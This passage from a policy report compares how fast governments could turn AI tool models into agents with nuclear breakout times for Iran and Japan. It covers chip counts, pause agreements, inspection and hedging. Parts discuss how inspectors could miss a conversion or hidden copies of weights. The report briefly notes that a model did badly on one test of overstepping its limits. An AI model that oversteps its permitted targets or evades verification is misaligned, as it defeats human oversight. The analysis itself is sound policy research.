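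For a model already trained to act, the high total is about thirty times the low one, and more than half of the high total is testing. How soon its owner has a usable agent therefore depends mainly on how much testing the owner requires. For a strong model never trained to act, nearly three-quarters of the high total is agentic training, so the time depends most on whether someone has already collected suitable tasks or demonstrations.

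None of the high figures allows for outright failure. DeepSWE's developers tried four runs that didn't improve their model, and a less experienced team could spend all six months on runs like these.

### How many copies the chips could run

An owner in a hurry will probably want more than one agent. A rough estimate takes one division:

number of agents = tokens per second from all the chips / tokens per second for each agent

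Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the top half for 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, all running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI first worked out how fast the chips could calculate and move data, then corrected the result with 111 measured runs of a closely related model. It assumed that each user expects at least 35 tokens per second. The output depends heavily on how much the model has to read:

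| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output of all chips, tokens per second | Output per chip | Agents per chip at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5,900 | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1,800 | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 150 | 4 |

Suppose, as an assumption, that a government has 10,000 of these chips and that its agents read about 25,000 tokens at a time. The chips produce about 17.6 million tokens per second, enough for

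17,600,000 / 35 ≈ 500,000 agents.

If the agents' records grow to 128,000 tokens, the same chips can run only about 42,000.

A separate benchmark gives a similar answer for the middle case. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes how the benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro, close to the 50 implied by Epoch AI's estimate. It also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt, so the chips for 500,000 agents would draw about eight megawatts, not counting cooling or networking.

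Older hardware runs far fewer agents. NVIDIA reports 1.4 agents per H200 chip, so 10,000 H200s would run about 14,000. The comparison favors the newer chip because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and thinks better settings could raise its score. The sources also give different speeds for these results. NVIDIA's technical post puts the easiest target at 30 tokens per second per agent, but Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA's company blog put it at 20.

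Real agents don't write at a steady 35 tokens per second. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) reports a median of 1.29 million output tokens and 7.05 hours of agent time for each finance paper that its agents re-examined, or roughly 51 tokens per second. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.6 averaged 78,000 output tokens in 2.8 hours on a body-tracking task, or only about 8 per second, presumably because the agent spent most of its time waiting for other programs to finish. The 10,000 chips could run about 350,000 agents at 51 tokens per second. They could run 2.2 million at 8 tokens per second, provided that the records of waiting agents don't fill the memory that working agents need.

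The number of workers that agents could replace also differs from the number of agents. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 output tokens as one researcher's working day, based on how much models wrote in eight-hour runs on a benchmark of AI research. An agent that writes 35 tokens per second around the clock produces about three million tokens a day, or six working days' worth. By this measure, 500,000 agents would do the work of three million researchers. But Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume AI systems that are as good as experts and cost no more to run than today's.

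In late 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* similarly estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how many tokens it takes to match a person's working day. The estimate covers only tasks that AI models can already do.

An owner whose chips already serve a tool model could switch them to agents within hours. The chips would support fewer agents than chat users, because agents work with longer inputs, which reduce output. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce one-fortieth as many tokens with the longest inputs it considered as with the shortest. An owner who has to rent extra chips might wait longer. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, so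 there may be few spare chips in a crisis.

### Catching up with a frozen frontier

The time budget for a group with no strong model assumes that its engineers know how to train one. If they don't, they also need time for research. Gan (2026) says in *Agreements Have a Clock* that this research time could shrink even while everyone obeys an agreement to stop training stronger models.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two countries with very capable future AI. The follower is six months behind the leader. Both agree to pause work on stronger models but continue safety research. The follower later resumes that work in secret, and Gan models how long it then needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

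The follower improves in two ways:

progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second term is *diffusion*, knowledge that spreads from the leader. In Gan's main scenario δ is 10.6%, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows, and the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own research. This is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing.

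The pause doesn't stop either country from installing more chips. Gan assumes that computing doubles every six months and that four times as much computing makes research twice as fast. After a year of pause, the follower's own research would therefore run at twice its original speed, and after two years at four times. The gap between the countries' models has not changed, but the follower could close it sooner:

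| Time into the pause when the follower breaks out | Main scenario | Follower with the leader's computing and no diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 year | 8.61 months | 2.37 months |
| 2 years | 5.74 months | 1.22 months |

Doubling the speed of research does not halve the catch-up time in the main scenario, because diffusion does much of the early work and doesn't get any faster. Gan's simplified version, which keeps the follower's research speed constant during the catch-up, shows this in one line:

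catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where u is diffusion divided by own research when the catch-up starts. A six-month gap and a 12-month catch-up imply a u of about 3.9 and a δ of about 13% in this version. Doubling the speed of research halves u and gives 8.2 months, and quadrupling it gives 5.1, not far from the full model's 8.61 and 5.74.

All these inputs are scenario assumptions about future systems. The frozen frontier is an AI that automates machine-learning engineering. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time follow judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the rate of diffusion to fit them. The 12 months is therefore an input to the model. The fall to 8.61 and 5.74 months is the model's result, and it depends on the growth of computing.

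Some of the assumptions are close to current figures. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI's figure of 3.4-fold yearly growth corresponds to a doubling every 6.8 months, although that figure measures the capacity to run models, not the computing available for research. Neither figure shows that the same gap or growth would persist during a pause.

The model also has no minimum length for a training run, so catch-up time falls towards zero as the pause continues. If a run takes three months, the follower can't actually catch up in 1.22 months. More chips or further training of an existing model could shorten the wait, but probably not to zero.

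Gan uses the shrinking catch-up time to work out how long an agreement could last. In units that Gan chose, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time. A country caught in time also ends up with 1.0. Cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5. If inspectors would discover a breakout at a steady rate of m per month, and the other country has w months to respond, this requires

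m × w ≥ −ln(0.68) ≈ 0.383.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Monitoring at level m costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056, so the window must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this after 18.9 months of pause, and the agreement is then no longer worth the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it means the agreement isn't worthwhile even at the start.

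Gan acknowledges having no evidence for how much countries value survival and control, so 18.9 months is an example and not a forecast. The definition of a successful breakout is also a problem. In the main scenario, a follower that breaks out at the start passes the frozen frontier, but the leader resumes after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. Overtaking matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower can use it to attack or make demands.

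The claim that growing computing power shortens breakout time is easier to accept than the date. A government that needs ten months to notice a breakout would notice in time at the start of the pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A year later, the same government would notice more than a month after the follower had caught up. Inspectors in Iran could see the stock of uranium that shortened the breakout time, but in Gan's scenario the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same while the breakout time shrinks.

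### Is AI breakout shorter than Iran's?

Nuclear breakout time covers only producing the material for a weapon, so comparing it with the time to finish an agent is misleading. A fairer comparison matches producing the material with pretraining a strong model, building the device with converting the model into an agent and testing it, and delivering the weapon with deploying the agent.

| Nuclear stage | Estimates for Iran | AI stage | Time budget |
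|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the material | At least 1 year under the 2015 limits, probably under 1 week in May 2025 | Pretraining, including any new data centre | 0 with a strong model, 3 to 18 months without one |
| Making the device | About 1 year (2022), several months in total (2023) | Conversion and testing | 3 days to 3 months for a model already trained to act, 4 days to 8 months for one never trained to act |
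| Delivery | Part of the "at least 3 months" for a deliverable weapon (before June 2025) | Fielding | 1 day to 3 months |

The owner of a strong model can obtain the material for AI breakout only slightly faster than Iran could for nuclear breakout in May 2025, although people often say that AI breakout would be far shorter. The owner needs no time because someone has already done the pretraining, just as Iran had already done most of the enrichment. A group that starts without a model needs three months or more, and up to a year and a half if it has to build a data centre. This overlaps with the year or more that Iran would have needed under the 2015 limits.

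The contrast is much clearer in the later stages, at least for a model already trained to act. Its owner could have a tested agent in three days to three months, while most official estimates were that Iran would need several months to a year to turn the material into a weapon. One reason is that AI developers publish their methods, so a team converting a model can download working scaffolds, demonstrations and training code, whereas a country building its first bomb has to rediscover much that other countries keep secret.

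The timing is less certain for a strong model that was never trained to act. If suitable training tasks already exist, turning it into an agent is likely to be quicker than building a nuclear bomb. If the owner has to create the tasks, conversion could take eight months, which is longer than the "several months" General Milley estimated in 2023 that Iran would need to build a bomb.

Breakout time also depends on what counts as a finished product. The AI equivalent of the crude device in Mossad's 15-day estimate is an untested agent running in a loop, which a programmer can build in an afternoon if the model already has agentic training. An agent that has undergone lengthy testing and has access to live systems could take three months, the same as the US minimum for a deliverable weapon. Comparing the untested agent with a deliverable weapon exaggerates the difference between AI and nuclear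 breakout times.

### Copying weights and spending uranium

Comparing breakout times leaves out a large difference in what each breakout produces. A nuclear breakout produces enough uranium for one bomb. Once the first AI agent works, the breakout time for the second is close to zero, because both can run on the same weights. A single set of weights can run as half a million agents on 10,000 chips, and the owner can run more by adding chips.

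Converting a model also leaves the original intact, whereas a country that tests its only bomb has to enrich more uranium before it can have another. If training ruins a copy of the model, the owner can delete that copy and start again, having lost only time and the cost of the chips. The owner can even try several methods at once and keep the best result.

Copying also makes the theft of model weights harder to notice than the theft of uranium. Inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium and find that some is missing, but copying a file of weights leaves the original unchanged, so there may be no loss to discover. The thief also skips pretraining.

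Chips are the part of AI most like uranium and centrifuges, since inspectors can find and count them. Algorithms and data are harder to track, so *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes chips that keep a tamper-evident log of what they do. The proposal covers development that takes huge amounts of computing, which would include pretraining a leading model. Converting a model into an agent takes far less. DeepSWE's final run, for example, used about 1/500 as much chip time. Inspectors looking for large training runs would probably miss such a conversion, just as inspectors who count centrifuges learn little about weapon design.

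## Hedging without fielding agents: Japan's example and its limits for AI

A government that can turn its tool models into agents within weeks might decide not to field any until it needs them. Japan has kept a comparable position on nuclear weapons for more than fifty years. It has a uranium enrichment plant and enough plutonium at home for about a thousand bombs, but it has renounced nuclear weapons and lets international inspectors check its nuclear material.

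### Plutonium, centrifuges and inspectors

Reactors produce plutonium as they use up uranium fuel, and reprocessing plants can separate it from the spent fuel. At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Office for Atomic Energy Policy, 2026). About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, and the other 34.5 were in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. In *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, Samuels and Schoff cite physicist Frank von Hippel's 2013 estimate that the plutonium then in Japan, slightly less than today, was enough for 1,000 weapons.

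Japan officially holds all of its plutonium as future reactor fuel. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) repeats Japan's principle of holding no plutonium without a specific purpose, and since 2018 the country's policy has been to reduce the stock. The total is still almost the same as at the end of 2011, and it may soon grow. Under the schedule in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), a new reprocessing plant in northern Japan is scheduled to produce 3.2 tonnes of plutonium in the 2030 financial year, while the fuel factory at the same site is due to use only 2.0 tonnes.

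Rokkasho also has an enrichment plant. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum puts its capacity at 112,500 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment work. The World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* gives 150,000 for the one group of centrifuges in operation. Making 25 kg of 90% uranium, roughly one bomb's worth, takes about 5,000 units if the plant starts from natural uranium. Even at the lower capacity, it could do that much work in

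5,000 / 112,500 × 365 ≈ 16 days.

The plant's operators have set up its centrifuges to make reactor fuel. To make weapons-grade uranium, they would have to rearrange the centrifuges or run the gas through them several times, and inspectors would probably notice. Still, Japan's breakout time is not much longer than Iran's was in May 2025.

However, the inspectors' access is very different. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use during 2025, and found no sign of secret material or activities. The published accounts are detailed enough to show small discrepancies. At the reprocessing plants, the measured stock for 2025 was 3.2 kg less than the recorded stock of about 3,800 kg. The Office for Atomic Energy Policy says such differences can come from measurement errors or from powder sticking to equipment. For comparison, the IAEA treats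 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

### Renouncing the bomb and keeping the option

In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them onto its territory. Japan signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. But Samuels and Schoff show that its leaders never meant to give up the ability to build a bomb. Sato privately called his three principles "nonsense". In 1957 an earlier prime minister had his legal office declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defence. In a 1969 study, the Foreign Ministry said that Japan would keep the economic and technical potential to make them whether or not it joined the treaty.

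Japan relies instead on the US "nuclear umbrella", a promise to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. A secret study that Sato commissioned in 1968 concluded that a Japanese bomb would harm the country's security, according to NTI's *Japan Nuclear Overview*. Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, still saw value in being able to build one, more as a signal to the United States than to Japan's enemies. In a 1971 memo, he argued that if Japan could develop considerable nuclear arms "at any time", the United States would worry about proliferation and want to maintain its guarantee.

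A signal works only if others can see it. When the 2011 Fukushima disaster threatened Japan's nuclear industry, senior politicians openly defended it on military grounds. Satoshi Morimoto, defence minister in 2012, called nuclear power the basis of a "latent deterrent".

Rivals also see the signal. In *Japan's nuclear ambition*, a column for China's state news agency, Zhou (2026) describes Japan's arms purchases and its officials' remarks, including the defence minister's July 2026 call for a security debate "without any taboos", as steps towards a bomb. According to UA.News' *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules*, the Japanese government intends to keep the three principles, but one proposal would allow nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, found that most of the Japanese strategic elites she surveyed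 oppose acquiring the bomb, though their views could change if South Korea built one or the United States reduced its military presence.

### Six months or five years

Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon range from a weekend to a decade. The shortest comes from unnamed experts whom Gary Sick, a former White House adviser, cited in a speech. Acton (2007) reports it with open disbelief in *Japan a "long weekend" from the Bomb*. The best-known estimate is six months. *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (Defense Priorities, 2025) cites a senior Japanese lawmaker for that figure and also gives an analyst's estimate of a couple of years for a device that fits on a missile.

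In *How Long For Japan To Build A Deterrent?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), Jeffrey Lewis tried to trace the origin of the six-month estimate. The earliest use he found was by an unnamed "local expert" in a British newspaper in 1986. A more exact version, 183 days, had circulated since the 1990s. Writers credited it to various unnamed officials in a Japanese magazine, but no writer gave a full citation, and Lewis began to doubt that the article existed.

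Lewis finds three to five years much more plausible. A Japanese government study gave the same estimate in 2006 and put the cost at $1.7 to $2.5 billion, although The Jerusalem Post's *Japan looked into developing nuclear warhead* reports that the government's spokesman denied the document existed. Al Majalla's *How Japan Could Go Nuclear* estimates that a careful programme would take three or four years, but says Japan could move faster if its government cared less about safety, secrecy, reliability and accuracy.

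| Who made the estimate | What Japan would have at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed experts, in Acton | A bomb | "A long weekend" |
| Senior lawmaker, in Defense Priorities | A nuclear weapon | As little as 6 months |
| Jennifer Kavanagh, in Defense Priorities | A device small enough for a missile | Within a couple of years |
| Al Majalla | A weapon from a careful programme | 3 or 4 years |
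| Japanese government study, in Arms Control Wonk | A small warhead | 3 to 5 years |
| US intelligence in 1967, in Arms Control Wonk | A warhead for a ballistic missile | 3 to 5 years |
| Longest estimates, in Samuels and Schoff | An arsenal that can survive an attack | At least 10 years |

As with Iran, much of the variation in estimates comes from different definitions of a finished weapon. Lewis suggests that estimates also differ because a commentator can imagine easily assembling a bomb from reactor fuel, while an official asking for billions in funding wants suitable material and a warhead designed to work with its missile.

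Samuels and Schoff list what Japan lacks, including expertise in warhead design, reliable missiles, a command system and a test site. Japan also seems to have little experience making metal parts from plutonium. Plutonium from power reactors would create further difficulties, so they think Japan would more likely use enriched uranium. Japan's large plutonium stock therefore reduces the time it would need to build a weapon by less than the stock's size suggests.

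### Does latency deter attack or invite it?

Scholars used to divide countries into those with nuclear weapons and those without. *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (Gavin, 2019) describes how newer research replaced this division with a spectrum that includes latency and hedging. In *Never Say Never Again*, the political scientist Ariel Levite reviewed known cases of countries that had moved towards nuclear weapons and turned back, and he used hedging to explain many of them. Japan was his clearest example, and he gave the United States much of the credit for the restraint he found.

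Levite's evidence on timing is weak. He claims Japan was within a few months of a weapon, but Lewis points out that this rests on a 1994 newspaper story about a British government report. Levite also did not look closely at whether Japan could use its spent fuel or deliver a bomb. These weaknesses matter less for his wider argument, because a hedge can influence other governments as long as they believe in it.

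Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) combines statistics with case studies and concludes that nuclear latency can strengthen deterrence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) compares how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran used latency to win concessions from more powerful countries. Each had to convince them that it would build the bomb if they refused and hold back if they agreed. That required enough capability to make the threat believable, but not so much that others would doubt the promise to hold back.

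Japan and Iran fit this picture, though two cases aren't enough to prove it. Both countries could make bomb material within weeks, but Israel and the United States bombed only Iran's plants. Iran had cut back monitoring, enriched uranium to 60% and made enemies of both attackers, while Japan had inspectors in its plants and the United States as an ally. A short breakout time therefore doesn't determine by itself whether a country is attacked, but the comparison can't show how much of Japan's safety comes from inspection and how much from its alliance.

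The Congressional Research Service's *Japan's Nuclear Future* warns that if Japan moved from hedging to building a bomb, it could set off an arms race with China, South Korea and Taiwan and damage its alliance with the United States.

### A hedge built from tool models

Suppose a government uses strong AI models to advise the people who defend its computer networks. The models explain alerts and suggest repairs, but a person carries out every repair. The government wants to be able to field agents if an attack moves too fast for its staff, but wants none on live systems until then. The conclusions below are inferred from the nuclear record and the conversion cases, not from observing a government that has tried this.

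The government would hold ready:

- the model's weights, with a copy at a second site;
- a scaffold that engineers update whenever the model changes;
- several thousand scored tasks in network defence, and recordings of good attempts at them;
- chips, which serve the tool models in normal times;
- accounts and access rules for the live network, approved but switched off;
- a closed test site with a replica of the network and no route to the internet.

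The government would also have to decide whether to give the stored model agentic training. With that training, it could have a tested agent in three days to three months. Without it, the government would have to train the model first, and the ready-made tasks might cut that training from months to a week or two if the model can already do enough of them for reinforcement learning to start. A model without agentic training resembles Japan's plutonium, most of which is in powder or finished fuel and would need a lot of work before it could go into a bomb. The choice may be limited in practice, because leading models on sale today already have agentic training.

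Everything on the list can become outdated, so the government would need regular drills. In each drill, engineers would receive an order without notice, convert a copy of the model into an agent, and have it defend the replica network against a simulated attack. They would time the process and check whether the agent stayed within its permitted targets. Afterwards they would practise stopping it, cancelling its accounts and undoing its changes.

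The people who approve risky actions need practice too. If 200 agents each made one request an hour, and each request took two minutes to judge, the government would need seven people on duty at all times.

The computing for such drills is cheap. At the prices given earlier, 300 test runs and a training run the size of DeepSWE's would cost about $156,000 per drill, or about $625,000 a year for four drills. Building the test site and paying the engineers would almost certainly cost much more.

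Japan can't rehearse like this because the treaty forbids it to build even one bomb for practice, so nobody knows which of the time estimates is right. An AI hedger can measure its conversion time directly, but each drill produces a working agent. The government can delete the agent afterwards, but outsiders couldn't confirm that it had. The drill itself is also risky, as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed. Under a strict version of hedging, the government would never build an agent. That would avoid this risk, but the government wouldn't know whether the conversion works.

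### What waiting costs

The shorter the conversion time, the less the government loses by waiting. A simple estimate is

expected yearly cost of waiting = p × L × T,

where p is the chance of a crisis in a given year, L is the loss for each day without agents, and T is the conversion time in days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 10% and L is $100 million. If conversion takes 3 days, waiting costs $30 million a year. If it takes 90 days, waiting costs $900 million. Now suppose that keeping agents on the live network all year would do $200 million more harm than good. Waiting is then the better choice as long as conversion takes less than 20 days.

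This weakens only one argument for fielding agents now, that they must already be in place when a crisis comes. If agents prevent more damage in ordinary times than they cause, the government has no reason to wait, however quickly it could turn tools into agents. The estimate also assumes that every day of a crisis is equally damaging. If an attacker does most of the damage in the first hour, a three-day conversion is almost as useless as a three-month one.

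The most serious drawback of waiting is lost experience. GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's test for overstepping but did badly in AISI's, which used different scenarios. A live network will produce situations that the designers of a closed test site did not think of. Inexperience also accounts for much of the difference between the six-month and five-year estimates for Japan, which has plenty of nuclear material but has never designed a warhead.

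The government could learn from companies that field AI agents and publish their incidents, but it would learn little about its own unusual software that way. It could learn more by fielding a few agents where mistakes do little harm, for example to sort old security logs that they can read but not change. This would no longer be a pure hedge, but it is probably still a better choice because it would give the staff practice with agents and leave the riskier work to people.

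### How much warning a promise gives

Suppose two rival governments each promise to hold only tool models and admit inspectors every 30 days. If one of them can convert a tool into an agent in three days and starts at a random time, there is a 3/30, or 10%, chance that an inspection takes place before it finishes. If conversion takes 90 days, inspectors will visit about three times during that time.

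Even an inspector who visits while a rival is running agents may see nothing unusual, because the same chips would be running the same model, or one with slightly different weights. Agents typically process longer inputs than chat models do, but so do tools that summarise long documents. A promise to hold only tools therefore gives little warning if the rival's model already has agentic training. It gives more if the model has never had that training and nobody has built the tasks for it, because conversion could then take months longer.

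Inspectors could instead count chips and look for large training runs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives a cautiously optimistic assessment of such checks. Early nuclear inspections concentrated on sites that countries had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Because Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, governments strengthened the system. The strongest version has had no known major failure. The paper recommends that governments start with a limited system for AI that they can extend quickly. They would also need ways to check chips without exposing the owners' secrets.

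Counting chips would put a ceiling on how many agents a government could run, though it would not show whether the government had converted its models. Monitoring large training runs would make it harder to train a much stronger model unnoticed. Neither limit is complete, and Finke points out that AI would keep improving under a cap on training compute because developers would still find better data and algorithms.

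Treaties often require a country to give notice before it leaves. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement to limit AI, based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far. That is suitable if an outsider still has to build such a data centre. But a country that already has the chips and a strong model could convert the model into an agent well within four months, and a country planning a surprise would give no notice.

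A stronger safeguard would give other countries control over something needed for conversion. More than three-quarters of Japan's plutonium is abroad, where Japan can't simply collect it. Sending model weights abroad wouldn't help, because their owner could keep a copy. Chips can't be copied, and Finke mentions proposals in which each country holds keys to the others' AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding them. A hedger that accepted this would be more believable, but would depend on its rivals' consent in the very crisis it was preparing for.

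### Fear of a surprise

If anyone with a tool model may be days away from having agents, a government that hears a rumour that its rival has started converting models has little time to check it. It might convert its own models just in case, and the rival could take this as confirmation of its own fears. The same could happen with nuclear weapons, as Govella's finding about South Korea suggests, but each step would take months or years.

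A frightened government might also attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a country that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disrupt the project, by anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

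A project to convert a tool model is a much smaller target than the projects they have in mind. DeepSWE's final run needed only 64 chips, which could be in almost any data centre. Destroying one site also leaves copies of the weights at others. An attack could still reduce the number of agents, but if it destroyed nine-tenths of the 10,000 chips in the earlier estimate, the remaining 1,000 could still run about 50,000 agents, which may be plenty for defending a network.

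Keeping copies of a model's weights at more than one site makes a surprise attack less tempting, which should calm a crisis. It also weakens the threat of sabotage that is supposed to deter a sudden conversion from tool to agent, but on balance it probably helps a hedger that fears attack. An AI owner can copy weights to a second site within hours, while Japan would need many years, and perhaps missile submarines, to build an arsenal that could survive a first strike. However, each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

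A government could also slow its own conversion to reassure its rivals. It might store only a model without agentic training, leave the training tasks with a separate agency, and require both agencies to approve their use. This follows Volpe's argument that too much capability undermines a promise of restraint. In the invented example, each extra day of conversion time would add $10 million a year to the expected cost of waiting. That could be worth spending to reassure a rival, but only if the rival believed the delay was real, and the government could avoid the delay by hiding a single copy of a fully trained model.
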